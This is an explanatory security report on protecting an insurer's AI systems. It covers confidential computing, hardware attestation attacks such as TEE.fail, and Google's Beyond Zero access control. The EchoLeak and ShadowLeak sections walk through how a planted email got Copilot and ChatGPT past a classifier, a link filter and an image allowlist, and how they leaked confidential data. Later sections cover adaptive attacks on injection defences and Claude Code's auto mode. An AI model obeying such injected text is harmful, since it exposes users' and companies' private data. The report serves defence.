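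Apple also planned for attackers who get hold of a server. It takes high-resolution images of each machine's components before sealing it with a tamper switch, then checks it again at the data centre while an outside observer monitors. If one server is compromised anyway, it can decrypt only a small share of requests.

### What outsiders can inspect

Apple publishes the software image of every production release, some of the source code and a tool that simulates one of the servers on a Mac. It also pays researchers who find flaws. To start recording users' requests, Apple would have to put the altered software in the public log, or users' phones would not connect. *PCC* (2024), an assessment by the security consultancy Trail of Bits, calls the design "exceptional".

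Apple allows itself up to 90 days after logging a release to publish the software image, so a bad release could in principle handle requests for three months before outsiders could study it. Researchers also have to work mostly from compiled programs, which are much harder to read than source code.

Users have to trust Apple's chips, its account of how it builds and inspects the servers, and the relay companies, Fastly and Cloudflare. According to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, these companies could collude with Apple to identify a user and route the request to a compromised server. The same article describes a flaw that Trail of Bits found in Meta's similar service, where a malicious server could recognise users by giving each one a different encryption key. Apple prevents this by publishing its keys in the log.

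### Google's service, and Apple's move to Google's cloud

Google launched a comparable service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. It runs Gemini models on Google's own accelerators, and TechInformed lists suggestions on the Pixel 10 phone and summaries of voice recordings among its first uses. A request can pass through several machines, so the machines check each other's attested credentials before exchanging data, according to Google's technical brief.

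NCC Group (2025), a security consultancy, reviewed selected parts of the system, including the source code of its front-end server and the relay that hides users' internet addresses. The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025) reports that the reviewers found a way to "unmask" some users by measuring timing in the relay. Google rated the risk low because traffic from many users makes the timings noisy. This noise would plausibly stop a casual attacker, but someone who could watch the relay for long enough might average it out.

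In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, using Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes two safeguards added for hardware that Apple doesn't make. A permanent ledger lists every machine in the fleet, and any component that could leak user data needs attestation from at least two independent vendors. Apple still approves all the software. Apple said at launch that the full protections would arrive gradually over the summer.

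### What an enterprise can rent

The insurer can't rent Apple's service, but cloud providers sell similar components. The main one is a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts so that the hypervisor can't read it. Recent NVIDIA GPUs extend this protection to AI workloads. The virtual machine encrypts data before sending it to the GPU, and the GPU decrypts it inside its own protected memory.

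*Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) describes two of Google's offerings. Cohere, a language model developer, sells a more complete service, and its *Security Model* specifies which parties the service is meant to exclude.

| What the insurer could rent | What it is for | What the insurer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Google's confidential G4 machines (in preview in June 2026) | Running its own model on an NVIDIA Blackwell GPU | Build, patch and check everything inside the virtual machine |
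| Google's Confidential Space with H100 GPUs | Combining data with other companies without showing it to them or to Google | Agree with them on the program that will process the data |
| Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted | Sending prompts that the infrastructure's operator can't read | Rely on Cohere to build the serving software |

The first option gives the insurer the most control but also takes the most work. A managed service is probably safer for a company without specialists, as long as the company's own software checks the attestation before sending anything. Cohere says its checks confirm that debugging is off, the GPU is in confidential mode and the software's fingerprints match.

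### Releasing a key only after attestation

Attestation can also protect the insurer's model from the company that hosts it. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes the procedure. The insurer packs its model server into a virtual machine image, signs the image and records its fingerprint. It then encrypts the model and keeps the key in its own key store, along with a policy that lists the software, firmware and GPU settings the insurer will accept. The hosting company receives the encrypted model, which it cannot use without the key.

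When the host starts the virtual machine, a verifier sends it a new random number. The machine gathers signed evidence from the processor and GPU, adds the fingerprints of its own software and ties everything to that number. An attacker can't reuse evidence recorded from an earlier successful check, because it contains the wrong number. The verifier rejects unexpected firmware, disabled security features and anything else outside the policy. If the evidence passes, the key store sends the key over a secure channel, and the virtual machine decrypts the model inside protected memory.

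Customers have to trust whoever runs the verifier. According to Microsoft's *Secure Key Release feature with AKV and Azure Confidential Computing (ACC)*, Azure's key service relies on Microsoft's own attestation service, so even a customer who wants to exclude Microsoft has to trust it for verification. Google now lets Confidential Space customers use a verifier run by Intel instead of Google's own.

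The insurer also has to update the policy with every patch, because each patch changes the fingerprint. It has to approve the new image before the server can start and withdraw approval of the old one, or an attacker could start the old image and exploit its known flaws.

### What the protection costs in speed

In the tests in the table below, confidential mode reduced throughput by anywhere from under 1% to 39%. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports the H100 results, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports those for the newer B200. The number of requests in progress limits the batch size, the number the GPU processes together.

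| Model | Hardware | Requests in progress | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | One H100 | 100 | 14% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | One H100 | 50 | 17% |
| Qwen3-8B, standard serving software | One B200 | 64 | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, modified serving software | One B200 | 1 to 32 | Under 1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters) | Eight B200s | 32 | About 3% |

Wang and colleagues give the first two losses as 16.7% and 20.2% because they divide by the slower speed, measured in confidential mode. Their figures are more useful for deciding how many GPUs to buy, since a service that loses 14% of its throughput needs about 17% more GPUs to make up for it.

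Most of the performance loss on a single GPU comes from the way the software uses it. The encrypted command channel adds about 12.25 microseconds to each job the processor sends to the GPU. Asad and Grunseid tested a 9-billion-parameter model that needed about 185 jobs for each round of output, which should add 2.27 milliseconds per round. With a batch of eight, the measured time per round rose by 2.28 milliseconds, from 4.51 to 6.79. A larger batch spreads this fixed delay over more requests, and bundling the jobs together removes most of it.

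The 39% loss has a different cause. Serving software normally copies finished tokens out of the GPU while the GPU works on the next ones, but in confidential mode the GPU has to wait for the copy. Moving the copying to a separate worker thread almost eliminated the loss. This change was not yet standard in June 2026, so a company that turned on confidential mode without changing anything else could easily have had the same loss.

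Encrypting the traffic between GPUs also slows work spread over several of them. Training on eight B200s took 11 to 13% longer in two tests and 24% longer in a third that used lower-precision numbers. The MiniMax model lost 14% of its performance when its answers were only 256 tokens long.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from low figures, but they explain their worst results as carefully as their best. Other tests found the same pattern. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, 2025) measured losses of 4 to 8% on H100s, and *EnclaveX* (2026) found that losses on the newer H200 were highest with small batches and short inputs. With only a few hundred handlers, the insurer would produce small batches and should expect a higher percentage loss, but it would probably have spare GPU capacity to absorb it.

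### TEE.fail and the other physical attacks

In 2025 researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a device fitted between a server's processor and its memory. According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), the first two, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked on older servers with DDR4 memory. In October the third, TEE.fail, extended the method to the DDR5 memory in current servers.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (*TEE.fail*, 2026) built their interposer for under $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. They also needed control of the server's operating system to steer the data they wanted into the one memory channel they could watch. An outsider would struggle to get both physical access and control of the operating system, but the server's owner already has them.

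The attack relies on a shortcut in the memory encryption, which produces the same encrypted result whenever the processor writes the same value to the same place. The researchers used these repetitions to build a dictionary of encrypted values. They then watched the processor sign an attestation and used the dictionary to work out the secret key. The key came from a fully updated Intel machine and let them sign false attestations for any computer.

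This also undermined NVIDIA's protection. Without breaking into a GPU, the researchers presented a genuine attestation from a GPU in another computer as their own, and ran AI work with no protection while passing every check. On AMD's latest servers, they extracted signing keys from a confidential virtual machine, despite a recent feature meant to stop attackers from studying its encrypted memory.

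The forged attestations are the most worrying result for the insurer. A criminal could buy a server, extract its key at home and use it to request the insurer's model key. The criminal would still need to obtain the encrypted model and pass the key store's identity check, but a dishonest employee of the hosting company might be able to do both.

Intel replied that such attacks remain out of scope for its technology. AMD gives the same reason for planning no fix in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't change the memory encryption in existing processors with an update. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) lists sophisticated physical attacks as out of scope for the protection on NVIDIA's GPUs too.

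The manufacturers' answer is consistent, because they had always said that the data centre must provide physical security. But many customers buy confidential computing so that they don't have to trust the data centre's operator. Flashbots, a research organisation that works on the Ethereum blockchain, points out that attestation confirms what code is running but not where.

Customers can close part of this gap by accepting only processors they know are in a secure building. Apple's ledger of machines in Google's data centres should serve this purpose, and under Apple's two-vendor rule, a forged Intel statement alone should not be enough. An ordinary customer has to ask the provider for comparable proof.

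*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used only software, without physical access, to extract the root secret behind attestation on AMD's older Milan processors. Google Cloud's *Release notes* record flaws in Intel's isolation firmware in February 2026 and in AMD-based confidential machines in April. The insurer's key-release policy should therefore require recent firmware and exclude processors that updates can't fix.

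### What the insurer still has to trust

If the insurer sets up confidential computing correctly, the hosting company's staff can't read prompts or weights from memory, and neither can a criminal who steals their passwords or takes over the hypervisor. They can still switch the machine off, and someone who can open the server and attach equipment remains a threat.

A flawed application also remains a threat, because attestation confirms only that the approved software is running. The white text in the customer's PDF would work just as well inside a confidential virtual machine, and so would a backdoor in the model. If attackers slipped malicious code into the image before the insurer approved it, as in the LiteLLM compromises, the hardware would correctly attest to the malicious version. Unprotected copies of the weights elsewhere are also a risk, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that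 insecure backups can defeat the protection.

The insurer's AI gateway is another weak point, because it normally reads every prompt on the way to the model. Google offers free software that encrypts prompts in the user's application and decrypts them only inside the protected model server, but the gateway can then no longer log or filter their contents. The insurer could instead run the gateway in a confidential virtual machine, which would keep the central log but add another image to approve and patch.

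If the insurer's claims database already sits unprotected with the same cloud provider, the insurer gains little by hiding its prompts from that provider. Confidential computing makes more sense when the insurer wants to run its model on machines owned by a company it would not otherwise trust with customers' medical records. In that case, it should insist on proof of where the machines are.

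## EchoLeak: stopping an AI assistant from leaking company data

Confidential computing can keep a cloud provider's staff from reading the insurer's data, but it doesn't help if the insurer's own AI assistant sends the data to an outsider. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw it called EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their company's emails, chats and files. An outsider could send an employee one email and later receive confidential company data, without the employee clicking on anything.

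*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, found in February 2024 and fixed that July, in which a malicious email also made the assistant gather data from the inbox. Unlike EchoLeak, that attack required the employee to click a link.

### How the data got out

Microsoft had several safeguards in place, and *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains how Aim Security got past each of them. The first was a classifier, a model that checked incoming text for instructions aimed at Copilot. Aim Security worded its email as a business request to the human recipient, and the classifier let it through.

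The email then stayed in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot about a topic related to it. Copilot's search added the email to the prompt alongside confidential files. This was safe only if the model treated the email only as information. Instead, the model followed the email's instructions and wrote sensitive details into a web address in its answer.

A filter was supposed to remove outside links from answers, but it caught only those written in the usual format. The employee would still have had to click a link that got through, so Aim Security used an image instead. Copilot's chat window loaded images automatically, and requesting an image sends its full address, including any data hidden there, to a server.

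The final safeguard was a list of sites from which the window could load images. The list included a Microsoft Teams service that fetched outside addresses on request, so the data went through Microsoft to the attacker. The lists of permitted destinations recommended for the insurer's gateway and training network have the same weakness if any server on them forwards requests elsewhere.

Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5. Microsoft said it knew of no customers attacked through the flaw. That may well be right, but customers can't easily check, because their logs would show only a request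 to a Microsoft address.

ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, was even harder for customers to detect. Hidden text in an email could make the tool search a connected Gmail inbox and visit a web address containing what it found. That web request came from OpenAI's servers, so it might never appear in the customer's browser or network records. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and there is no public evidence of victims.

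### Why permission checks did not help

Copilot worked with the employee's permissions. The employee was allowed to read both the email and the files, and the answer appeared on their screen, so every access check gave the correct result. Red Hat recommends limiting the assistant to documents its user may open. This reduces how much an attacker can take from one employee but doesn't prevent the leak.

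The checks did not cover what could happen once an outsider's text and confidential files were in the same prompt. Willison (2025) warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an attacker may be able to steal data from any system that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world.

Willison counts EchoLeak as an example. Copilot could send data out just by displaying an image. Someone reviewing its tools might have missed this, because Copilot could not send emails by itself.

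The insurer's claims assistant has all three elements because it reads customer files, opens PDFs from outsiders and drafts replies. But Willison's rule is about stolen data, and the insurer also has to protect payments. If white text in a PDF gets the assistant to change the account number on a payment, the insurer can lose money without any private data leaving the company.

### The argument that injection may never be fixed

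The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises companies to assume that some prompt injections will succeed. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the NCSC published in December 2025, warns that the popular comparison with SQL injection encourages false hopes of a complete fix. Training a language model or marking text as data can only imitate the separation between instructions and data that a database enforces, because the model only predicts the next token.

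David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing its own. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but with a language model they can only make the trick less likely to work and limit the damage. If a company can't accept the remaining risk, a language model may not be suitable for the job.

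This argument is based on how current models work, so it doesn't rule out future models doing better. It's still a good reason to distrust any product that promises to stop all injection.

### Filters against attackers who adapt

Developers often test a defence by running a fixed set of known attacks against it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defences the way a determined attacker would. They repeatedly tried an attack, scored the result and used the score to improve the next attempt. Some of their attacks came from automated methods and others from an online competition with more than 500 participants. These are their results for defences against prompt injection:

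| Defence | How it works | Success rate of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text so the model can tell what to trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist injected instructions | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Use a separate detector to flag suspicious text | Above 90% |
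| PIGuard | Uses a separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the first two defences, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign.

The automated attacks on the detectors had an unrealistic advantage because they could see each detector's confidence score. Human competitors got less feedback, but collectively they succeeded in every one of a selected set of scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. Several of the researchers also helped design CaMeL, a competing type of defence, which is a reason to read their conclusions carefully. But they checked every successful attack by hand, and they still recommend detectors for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

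A case from August 2026 shows that an AI system can block every attack in a test and still be vulnerable to one designed for it. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, has a mode in which an automatic safety check replaces requests for the user's approval. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that an outside firm ran 72 injection scenarios against this mode ten times each, and none succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then built an attack specifically for this mode, and it worked in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of tries.

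Rehberger's web page led the agent to download and unpack an archive, and then to write its own script, which inadvertently loaded one of the attacker's files. A filter that looks for malicious instructions would have found little, because the page did not tell the agent to do anything harmful. Running the script in a sandbox with no credentials or internet access would have limited the damage whatever the web page contained.

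The earlier score, based on 720 successful defences, was also weaker evidence than it might seem, because the firm had used only 72 different scenarios. Even if those were a random sample of one kind of attack, seeing no attacks succeed would be compatible with a true success rate of about 4%. The score sets no upper limit on the success rate for new kinds of attack.

### Why a low rate can still be unsafe

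The best current models resist most attacks. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* hides attacks in realistic office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and counts how often the attacker achieves their goal. PromptArmor sells AI security services and bases its attacks on ones its researchers have found, so its rates don't measure the risk from an ordinary day's email.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Margin of error, in percentage points |
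|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | 2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | 2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | 3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | 4.2 |
| Muse Wonder | 15.2% | 5.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 31.4% | 6.6 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% | 7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | 4.0 |

The differences among the top models are small compared with the margins of error, but the gap between the best and worst models is large enough to affect which one the insurer buys. Kimi K3.1 Pro did worse than Kimi K3, so newer models aren't always safer. In September 2026, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an outside injection test, but that doesn't establish that it is robust enough for a particular job.

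An attacker doesn't have to stop after one attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 2.4% chance of success, the attacker has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 29 attempts and a 91% chance in 100. Sending a hundred PDFs costs almost nothing. A 2.4% miss rate would be tolerable in a spam filter, where one missed message does little harm, but one successful injection could expose a whole claims file.

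Real attempts are not independent, because some set-ups resist the same attack every time. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards. The formula gives an 86% chance of success within ten attempts, but the measured rate was only 78.6% by the 200th. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%. In a restricted programming environment, all 200 attempts failed. The information and actions available to a model may therefore matter as much as the choice of model.

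Monitoring helps by limiting the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 2.4% chance of success and the security team blocks an attacker after five failures, the attacker has only an 11% chance of succeeding before being blocked. David C recommends logging failed tool calls because an attacker will probably need some practice. But attackers can change email addresses, or practise on their own copy of the same product, where the insurer can't see them.

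### Removing one of the three elements

It's more reliable to design the system so that a successful injection achieves little. For an assistant that only answers questions, the easiest element to remove is usually the route by which data can leave. The insurer can display links as plain text, block outside images and give the assistant no tool that contacts other systems. EchoLeak shows why these measures need testing in the finished product, because a chat window or a trusted service can let data out without being on the list of tools.

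The insurer could instead keep outsiders' text away from the assistant. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft introduced options to stop Copilot from using external communications in some contexts. An employee who turns this on can no longer have Copilot summarize a customer's emails, which may be what they wanted it for.

The claims assistant needs customers' documents, so splitting the work between two models makes more sense. One model reads the repair estimate without access to anything else and fills in a form with the total cost, the date and a type of damage from a fixed list. Ordinary software rejects any entry that doesn't fit its field, and the second model works with the form and the private claim file. A dishonest repair firm can still inflate the total, but it can't pass a sentence of instructions through a field that accepts only a number.

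This follows David C's recommendation that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. The drawback is that the form leaves out anything its designers didn't expect, such as a note that the ceiling might collapse.

### Following one request through CaMeL

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, lets an assistant keep all three elements but controls how data moves between them. It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to use two models, one that plans actions and another that reads untrusted text. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works.

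Suppose the claims handler asks the assistant to summarise the burst-pipe estimate and email the summary to a colleague, Maria Lopez. The PDF contains an instruction, in white text, to send customers' bank details to an outside address.

The planning model receives the handler's request and descriptions of the tools, but not the PDF. It writes a short program, which in simplified form might look like this:

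```
estimate = read_claim_file("burst-pipe estimate")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise this", estimate)
address = staff_directory("Maria Lopez")
send_email(to=address, body=summary)
```

An interpreter, the software that runs the program, fetches the PDF, stores its text under the name `estimate`, and passes it to the quarantined model, which has no tools. The white text may well influence this model, but at worst it can spoil the summary. The PDF can't add steps to the program, which looks up no bank details and sends only one email.

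The interpreter also records where each piece of data came from. Before sending the email, it checks the insurer's security policy, which might allow claim information to be sent only to staff working on that claim. Maria's address came from the staff directory and she is working on the claim, so the interpreter sends the email.

If the handler had asked to send the summary to the address printed on the estimate, the fixed program would not have been enough, because whoever wrote the PDF would have chosen the recipient without adding a step to the program. The policy covers this case. The interpreter records that the address came from an untrusted document, so it can block the email or ask the handler to confirm it.

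A design like this would have stopped EchoLeak only if it also treated displaying the answer as a way of sending data. Otherwise, a quarantined model that had read both the malicious email and the confidential files could still have put secrets into an image address.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a related Microsoft design called FIDES. FIDES labels data by confidentiality and trustworthiness, and applies fixed rules to these labels to determine which actions to allow.

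### What CaMeL costs

Researchers disagree about how many useful tasks CaMeL can complete. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says it performs about as well as an unprotected agent. But when *SecureClaw* (2026) tested it on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated tasks and attacks, CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks (29.9%), though none of the 629 attacks against it succeeded. SecureClaw, a competing system, completed 59 of the ordinary tasks but let a few attacks through.

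The low figure comes from a competitor that had to adapt CaMeL's code to run the test, so it may be unfair. The security policies probably explain much of the disagreement too. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which also favours a different system, found that with its policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. With the policies off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on one model. Peters-Gill and colleagues found only a modest loss of usefulness with the strongest models, but they tested CaMeL without policies. Their result is encouraging for the fixed program but doesn't settle how much usefulness is lost with the full protection.

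Some loss seems unavoidable, because the planning model must write its program before the document is read. If the estimate covers two separate claims, an ordinary agent can change its approach, while CaMeL can only take a branch already in the program. More capable models should be better at anticipating such cases.

CaMeL also requires more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens for the median AgentDojo task, using an older OpenAI model. A one-cent request would cost nearly three cents, which is trivial compared with the cost of a claims handler's time. For agents that operate a computer through its screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports a rise from 13,120 to 456,105 output tokens over 17 tasks, at a total cost of $5.40. Delay may be a bigger obstacle than price. *The Attack and Defense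 Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) describes this kind of tracking as impractical for agents that have to respond quickly.

### Where tracking the data stops working

If the handler asks the assistant to open a file and follow the instructions in it, no system can easily distinguish the file's legitimate instructions from an attacker's. In one such test in *The LLMbda Calculus*, CaMeL's planning model wrote a program that could call any tool named in the file. The attack succeeded with the policies turned off.

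*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out further gaps in CaMeL. The system trusts the user's request completely, so if a handler pastes a customer's email into the request, any attacker's text in it goes straight to the planning model. The quarantined model can also return a false summary, which might persuade Maria to approve a bad claim. An attacker may also learn something from side effects, such as whether the agent visited a web page.

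The protection can also fail when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each with its own CaMeL protection, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. They had hidden an instruction in the applicant database. The coordinating agent treated the summary as untrusted data, but then included it in a written request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

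Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data between agents separately and keeps the record of where the data came from. In their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and never with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% is a poor guide to the danger for the same reason as Claude Code's perfect score. An attacker who knows that the agents pass text to each other can target that exchange.

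The insurer may not need a planning model for claim payments, its riskiest work. These payments all follow much the same steps, so the insurer's developers can write the program themselves. The model can read the estimate and suggest an amount, while ordinary code takes the account number from the customer's verified record and never from a document. Customers have to log in to change their account number, so instructions hidden in white text in a PDF can't send the payment to a different account.

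## Google's Beyond Zero: authorising each action by people and agents

A hand-written program can handle claim payments, but the insurer's staff will also want agents that search files, compare reports and update records in an order that isn't planned in advance. The quickest way to set up such an agent is to run it under the employee's own account, but this gives it every permission the employee has accumulated, and it can use them all within minutes.

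In *Beyond Zero*, Valente and Zalewski (2026) propose checking each action separately, whether a person or an agent takes it. Both work on security at Alphabet, Google's parent company. Their proposal extends BeyondCorp, Google's earlier security design, which stopped treating a connection to the office network as a reason for trust. Adkins and Ramamoorthy (2026) announced the new design on 27 July in *Going Beyond Zero* and called Google's own use of BeyondCorp a success.

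### Why an application is too large a unit

BeyondCorp assumes that people make the requests, that they work at human speed, and that an application is the right unit of access. Valente and Zalewski think none of these assumptions holds for agents. A claims handler might open 40 files in a day, while an agent could open 400 to answer one question. An analyst who reviews the logs the next morning would be too late to stop the agent. Attackers can move just as fast, according to Google's announcement. *What is Beyond Zero?* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) quotes the announcement on the danger to powerful credentials.

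Companies have always given staff more access than they need, often without harm because people seldom use all of it. The speed of AI agents mostly makes this older problem worse. A company could respond by cutting everyone's permissions, which doesn't require AI. Valente and Zalewski's case for doing more depends on work changing too often for fixed permissions to keep up. They want an "access bubble" that grows and shrinks with the task.

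### From staff records to a decision

Judging whether an action makes sense requires information about what everyone is supposed to be doing, so the system uses AI to build a model of the company from personnel files, project records and similar sources. The model covers each person's role, seniority, team and current work, for example an assignment that involves only three named customers. It also records how sensitive each document is and links each agent to the person who controls it. The AI turns all this into simple attributes ahead of time, because analysing sources such as an organisation chart during each request would take too long.

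Another component collects records of activity. Servers supply access logs, employees' devices report on their browsers, files and running programs, and agents supply their prompts, plans and tool calls. The system keeps processed data in a fast store for immediate decisions and the full records in a larger one for later analysis.

The reasoning engine uses the model and the records. Its fast checks apply written rules to the stored attributes, and can stop a support worker from opening a VIP customer's data. Slower inference looks for patterns across many actions, such as an employee opening 500% more files than colleagues in similar jobs. The engine allows an action, denies it or issues a challenge. It uses the result in later decisions, including those about other applications.

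A challenge requires the person to provide something that might settle the doubt, such as a written reason, a touch of a security key, a manager's approval or a selfie. A containment removes some or all of their access. Passing a challenge lifts some containments, but others may last until the security team has interviewed the person and their manager.

A set of fixed rules, which Valente and Zalewski call the "floor", sits beneath these variable judgements. At the insurer, one rule might be that no agent may change a customer's bank details. An engineer can read and test that rule, which is much harder with an AI's judgement. As long as the engine can only add restrictions, a bad judgement may miss an attack or interrupt someone needlessly, but it can't allow anything the rules forbid.

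The design weakens this guarantee in two ways. Some of the fixed rules use attributes that an AI inferred, so a rule about highly confidential documents won't protect one that the AI misclassified as routine. Valente and Zalewski also expect mature systems to waive some checks, such as the security key for someone who appears at their usual time and place. An attacker who imitates that pattern would then face fewer checks than under fixed rules alone.

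### SalesGenie and the strategy document

The paper's main example involves SalesGenie, an internal agent with permission to read sales reports. While working for an employee, it tries to query a highly sensitive planning document in Google Drive.

Under BeyondCorp, the system checks that the agent and the employee both have valid identities, a certificate from an approved machine and permission to read sales reports. They do, so it allows the query.

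Beyond Zero looks up more facts. The employee works only on financial services accounts in the Northeast, and their risk score is raised because they recently tried to open material that had little to do with that work. The document has the highest confidentiality grade because someone could use it for insider trading, and normally only the strategy and finance teams open it. A policy requires a matching work assignment for documents of that grade. The employee doesn't have one, so the engine issues two challenges. The employee has to confirm that they meant the agent to open the document, and then get approval from the team that owns it.

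In the example, the employee fails the challenges. Meanwhile, slower inference examines the employee's recent activity and might find an attempt to take data out of the company. The system then contains the employee.

| | BeyondCorp | Beyond Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Facts used | Identity, device, permission to read sales reports | Also the employee's accounts and recent behaviour, the document's grade and its usual readers |
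| First decision | Allow | Two challenges |
| Follow-up | An investigation afterwards, if anyone starts one | Automatic review within minutes, then loss of access |

The request for confirmation is probably the most useful step, because an employee who had asked only for sales figures could refuse the query if hidden text in an email had caused it.

But the comparison overstates the benefit of the new design. Google Drive already lets owners share a file with named people and groups. If the owners had shared the planning document only with strategy and finance, Drive would have denied SalesGenie access without any AI. A correct access list would have been enough in this example, although Valente and Zalewski consider such lists too coarse. Here, Beyond Zero adds protection for files that somebody shared carelessly, and a large company usually has many of them.

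### Counting the false alarms

Valente and Zalewski report no measurements, such as a false-alarm rate, the delay per request or the number of attacks stopped. The scale is also unclear, because they describe existing infrastructure straining under tens of millions of actions per second but a new system that handles thousands of decisions. Part of the system evidently exists already, since InfoQ (2026) quotes a LinkedIn post in which Valente says Google has long been well ahead of others in continuously authorising every action. Google therefore probably has figures it could publish. Until it does, the case for Beyond Zero rests on reasoning about the design.

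Because attacks are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false challenges than genuine ones. Suppose the insurer has 300 handlers whose agents each take 400 actions a day, or 120,000 in all, and that one action in 100,000 is malicious. If the engine challenges 90% of the malicious actions and 0.1% of the harmless ones, it challenges about 120 harmless actions a day and one malicious one. Each handler gets a false challenge every two or three days, which seems bearable, but would get four a day if the agents took ten times as many actions.

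People who get many pointless approval requests learn to accept them without reading. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, warns of this "consent fatigue" and compares it to a known attack in which criminals send login prompts until the victim accepts one. Beyond Zero should request approval less often than a system that requires approval for every action, but nobody outside Google can tell how much less often.

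Some false alarms would lead to containment. Valente and Zalewski expect software to make the vast majority of these decisions and people to review only a tiny percentage. An employee who had legitimately taken on unfamiliar work could therefore lose access before anyone looked at the case.

Many such mistakes would come from out-of-date context. For example, a claims handler covering for a sick colleague opens unfamiliar claims, but the personnel records may never show the temporary change in duties. Preparing attributes in advance makes this worse, because the engine then bases its decisions on older data.

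Running inference before every action would delay the agent. If it takes 40 actions in sequence, a 10-millisecond check on each adds 0.4 seconds, while two seconds of inference on each adds 80 seconds. Valente and Zalewski therefore do as much inference as possible beforehand and leave some until afterwards, when the agent may already have read the secret document. The insurer can hold a payment for a few minutes without upsetting anyone, so slow checks suit payments better than searches.

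### Watching the staff, and fooling the judge

In another of the paper's examples, an administrator logs in as usual but uses a second window to look up basic facts about the system that any experienced employee would know. Beyond Zero records this as a sign of risk. When a burst of administrative operations follows, it stops them and prompts the administrator to touch their security key.

A thief using a stolen account might well behave like this, but so might a new employee or someone back from a year's leave. To tell them apart, the company has to monitor what its administrators look up, when and where they work, and which programs they run. Valente and Zalewski propose no limits on how long a company keeps these records or whether managers may use them to judge performance. In much of Europe, an employer would probably have to settle both questions before switching the system on. The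 records would also be useful to an attacker, since they show who can open the most sensitive files and what behaviour the system classes as normal.

An attacker can also try to deceive the engine. Its slower inference uses prompts, plans and written justifications, some of which the attacker may have written. An attacker who has read the victim's email, for example, can give a convincing reason for needing a file. The adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues usually got past injection detectors, and there is no obvious reason why a reasoning engine built on similar models would be immune.

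The fast checks are harder to fool because they compare stored attributes without reading the attacker's text. An attacker might still influence those attributes beforehand, perhaps by opening a few more files each week until a large download looks normal. A physical key or approval from a second person is a better challenge than a written reason, since neither depends on how well the attacker writes.

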